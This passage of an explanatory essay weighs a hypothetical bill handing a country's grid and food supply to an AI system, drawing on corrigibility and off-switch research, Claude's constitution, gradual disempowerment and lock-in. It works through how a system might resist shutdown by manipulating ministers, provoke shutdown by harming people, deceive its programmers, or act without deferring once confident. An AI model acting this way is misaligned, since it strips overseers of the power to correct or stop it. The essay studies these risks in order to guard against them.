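| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. However, two of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unassisted work over three years at a single centre, but notes that some of the researchers had developed the tool.

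These results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the invented country's operators might be able to relearn their jobs, but the country would have to survive the weeks this took.

Colonoscopy is also a mild test of skill loss, because the doctors performed every examination themselves and the AI only marked places on a screen. Under the bill, the operators could go six months without touching the controls.

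A longer mandate could also keep new staff from learning the job. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes losing a skill from "never-skilling", in which beginners never acquire it because AI does the work that would have taught them. If parliament kept renewing the mandate for three years, recruits who joined the control room on day 1 would by then be among its senior staff without ever having run the grid by hand.

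### Information that comes from the system

For six months the system has set each household's ration and each lorry driver's route. If it keeps sending instructions on day 181, a driver will get two routes, one from the ministry and one from a system that has rarely been wrong. She may well follow the system's. Ministers who are legally in charge still can't govern if drivers ignore them.

Suppose the system stops giving orders but still publishes statistics. It might report, accurately, that 200 more people died in the first week after ministers took back control than in the week before, without mentioning that a cold spell had begun. The engineers and meters that parliament needs for its renewal votes could supply the missing context, but the public would have to hear it from a source other than the system and have a reason to trust that source.

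Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect AGI to disturb the balance between states and citizens by changing how democratic governments receive feedback from the public, automating officials' discretion, and reorganising agencies around large technical systems. By day 180, all three changes would be partly under way in the invented country. The paper recommends institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight, which is sensible advice but easier to follow before a handover than after one.

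### A system that resists being stopped

In the cases so far, the system has obeyed the law or, at worst, kept sending messages that nobody had turned off. A more capable system might act to keep its powers. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares such a system to an employee crafty enough to block every attempt to fire him, by using legal technicalities or manipulating his colleagues.

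Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, explain why this could happen without any malice or instinct for survival. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it keeps running and keeps that goal. A system told to minimise deaths could therefore resist being switched off for the same reason that it would recommend its own renewal. They call a system corrigible if it meets at least four conditions:

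- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It repairs safety measures that break, such as an off switch, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it, and any new system it builds is corrigible too.

Engineers can easily make a simple program stop when somebody presses a button. This is harder with a system capable enough to disable the button or talk people out of pressing it. Engineers could give the system a second goal by rewarding it for shutting down once somebody presses the button, but it is hard to set the right size of reward.

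Suppose the system scores 100 for finishing its work, and there is a 50% chance that ministers will press the button. It could manipulate them into being less likely to press it, cutting the chance to 10%, or behave badly enough to raise the chance to 90%. Either trick distracts it slightly, so it would score only 95 if it then finished its work. Its expected scores are:

| Score for shutting down | Acts honestly | Prevents shutdown | Provokes shutdown |
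| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 60 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

If the score for shutting down is too low, the system does best by preventing shutdown. If it is too high, the system does best by provoking shutdown, perhaps by harming people until ministers switch it off. Honesty is the system's best option only in the middle row, and engineers would have to keep the two scores equal as circumstances changed. Even then, the system would be indifferent to being switched off, so it would have no reason to repair a broken shutdown button.

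Soares and colleagues wanted a design in which the system shuts down on command, doesn't prevent or cause the command, builds only successors that also obey it, and otherwise does its normal work. In 2015 they knew of no design that met all these requirements. They also doubted that penalties for deception would help, because a system with a reason to deceive would look for ways to mislead people that the penalty didn't cover. Parliament would face the same problem if it relied on a clause in the system's goals that forbade resistance.

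### The off-switch game

A system that is unsure what people want might have a better reason to accept shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

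Suppose the AI system is considering closing a mountain road to save fuel. It assigns a 60% chance that the closure is worth +10 to people and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Closing the road at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the system defers to a minister who always judges correctly, she allows the closure if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The system therefore has a reason to keep her off switch working, because her decision gives it information it lacks.

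If the minister has probability *e* of misjudging a closure, either by blocking a good one or by allowing a bad one, deferring to her is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 6 − 14*e*. This beats switching off as long as *e* is below 3/7, or about 43%, so her judgment only has to be somewhat better than a coin toss.

The margin shrinks quickly as the system becomes more certain:

| System's confidence that the closure is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is best if the minister errs less than |
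| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 9.5% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | never |

A system that is 100% confident that closing the road is right has nothing to learn from the minister. By its calculation, deferring to her is at best as good as acting, and only if she never makes a mistake. A system that thinks her judgement is hopeless switches itself off at 60% confidence, but at 95% it closes the road without asking her.

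"The Off-Switch Game", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child can't judge how well the car is driving. A very capable government system might come to treat the public in much the same way. It would be more confident than ministers and have a long record of their mistakes, so it would have the least reason to defer to people just when they would find it hardest to overrule. The danger is somewhat smaller in the paper's model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

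Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programming error can also remove a system's reason to defer. That reason depends on the system treating a shutdown order as information about what is valuable, and it may stop doing so if programmers describe the possible values incorrectly. Suppose they list deaths, hunger and cost as the things people might care about but leave out being able to stay in one's village. After six months of data, the system may be certain how people weigh the three listed items. If villagers then demand that it stop moving them to the city, it will attribute the demand to confusion. Carey would prefer a system that obeys shutdown orders as long as one small, verified module works correctly, even if the programmers got the values wrong, but finds difficulties with the simple ways of building such a system.

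The game has a further limitation when applied to government, because it gives the system a reason to stop only when an order to stop is evidence that stopping would be better. Parliament has the right to end the mandate because the emergency is over, even if the system still manages grain better than ministers do. Parliament therefore needs a system that will stop even when stopping makes things somewhat worse.

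### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic, a leading developer, asks for roughly that in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave and plays a part in training them. It tells Claude generally to put safety ahead of its other ethical principles during the present stage of AI development. Safety here means not undermining properly authorised people when they act as a check on AI, for example by telling it to stop. The request applies "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning", whereas a machine in the off-switch game has no reason to defer once it is confident.

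Anthropic argues that training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values or mistaken beliefs without anyone, including the model, noticing. A model's confidence is therefore poor evidence that people needn't correct it. Anthropic says its model, Claude, may object to something it finds wrong and decline to help, but should not resist correction through deception or sabotage.

The constitution also distinguishes between gradually letting AI systems do more as trust in them grows and giving them high-stakes power that people can't revoke. It calls for extreme caution about the second and says Anthropic wants to avoid such decisions for now wherever possible. Passing the permanent version of the bill would be such a decision.

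A government that wanted to use such a model would still need to know whose corrections the model would accept. Claude's constitution gives Anthropic's official processes the final say when those overseeing Claude disagree about safety, so the invented parliament might lose a dispute with Anthropic. The constitution also covers only general-access models. Anthropic has some specialised models that don't fully fit it, and a system for running a country's grid and food supply might well be specialised.

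The document describes the behaviour Anthropic intends, and the company warns that Claude might not always behave that way. Rost calls it an open research question whether anyone can build a system that is capable enough to resist correction but still accepts it.

Parliament therefore shouldn't let a food supply depend solely on the system's willingness to stop. A disposition to accept correction is well worth having, as long as another safeguard would still work if that disposition failed.

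### Losing control without deciding to

People may also lose control gradually, without any AI system refusing to return it or any parliament voting to give it up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system seeks power. The losses can reinforce one another. For example, people who no longer matter to the economy may have less political influence to protect their incomes.

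In the invented country, the ministry might close its planning office in the third month to save money. The university might then drop its course for grid operators because the graduates can't find jobs. By the second winter, newspapers might print the system's figures because they have no others. Each choice is reasonable and none is intended to make human government impossible, but ending the mandate would not reverse any of them.

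People could ask their AI systems to warn them about such changes and help resist them, but Kulveit and colleagues think this may not be enough, because anyone who holds back from relying on AI can lose out to competitors who don't. For example, a ministry that keeps its planners will look wasteful beside one that dismissed them.

Another objection is that people can keep political influence without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet few politicians dare to ignore them. States that rely on oil revenue are a rough test, since they depend less on taxing their citizens. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore protect people even when the state does not depend on their work or taxes. The original argument is about conditions that have never existed, and it is more convincing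 as a list of things to watch than as a prediction.

If people did lose control, they might not get it back for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could make an institution far more stable than any in history. Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors interpret the rules differently. A digital system could store exact copies of its goals, compare them to detect errors, and consult an unchanged earlier version of itself about what a rule meant. The paper argues that if the institution was also powerful enough to prevent any rival from disrupting it, it could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years.

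They claim only that this would be technically feasible, not that it will happen. Developers would need to give AI systems stable goals, which they can't yet do reliably, although a system might also lock in goals that nobody chose. The institution would also need to have no serious rivals. The invented country imports spare parts and has neighbours, so its system would be easier to dislodge than Goertzel's Nanny, which would control the whole world.

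Lasting stability can be good, and most people would welcome a permanent end to slavery. But an institution that can't change can't correct its mistakes, and people in earlier centuries were confident about many rules that later generations rejected.

### Keeping a return possible

Before it switches the system on, Parliament can prepare to take back control later. Every precaution uses something scarce in an emergency, so supporters of the bill will be tempted to cut the precautions first.

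The most direct way to keep control recoverable is to keep services within limits that people can manage. On the invented grid, the system would have to hold 150 megawatts in reserve, as human operators do, and leave the extra 100 unused. Clinics would then lose no power on day 181, but they would go without the extra power for the whole mandate, when they need it most. A compromise would be to use the extra power only for things that can stop at short notice, such as pumping water into storage tanks.

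A parallel human administration would keep enough trained people in every area of government to take over. They would need real work, such as planning each day's power cuts and comparing their plan with the system's. This would take people away from urgent jobs. If the country has 90 grid engineers and 40 of them are shadowing the system, only 50 are left to repair the lines.

Rehearsing the return of control would show whether those people can take over. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice for doctors for a similar reason. If ministers ran the invented country for one day a month, the clinics and bakeries would lose their extra 100 megawatts that day, and inexperienced operators might cause a blackout. Rehearsing one region at a time would limit the damage but would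 not test whether people could run the whole grid at once.

Rehearsals may be better at revealing lost skills than at preserving them. In the Polish study, doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused that drop, rehearsing one day a month would do little to keep an operator in practice, though it would still reveal whether someone had removed the manual switches.

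To provide independent data, inspectors would have to count grain and read meters themselves, and their figures would have to be published by a radio service or in printed notices that the system doesn't control. The inspectors would use fuel that could have delivered food. Their figures would sometimes conflict with the system's, and hungry people might not know which to believe. The ministry could reduce the confusion by publishing both sets of figures from the first day, so that people were used to seeing both before they had to choose.

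Parliament also needs an off switch it can operate itself. Rost argues that the power to shut a system down must be guaranteed technically as well as in law, and that using it must not require abilities that the body giving the order lacks. A parliament that needs the developer's engineers to stop the system depends on their cooperation. Manual breakers and separate keys held by parliament's own staff would be better, but any switch that can stop the system is also a target for saboteurs. Requiring several keys at once would make sabotage harder but would also slow down a legitimate shutdown.

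Finally, the bill could start returning control early. People might take back control of food on day 150, fuel on day 160 and electricity on day 170, so that any problems appeared while the system could still help. The system would then run each service for up to a sixth less time than the country wanted.

The burden of these precautions counts against the handover. In the earlier calculation, the expected harm was 6 units for a reversible handover and 8 for using the system as an adviser. If the precautions add more than 2 units, using the system as an adviser is the better choice. It also requires fewer precautions, because operators who make the decisions themselves every day don't have to rehearse.
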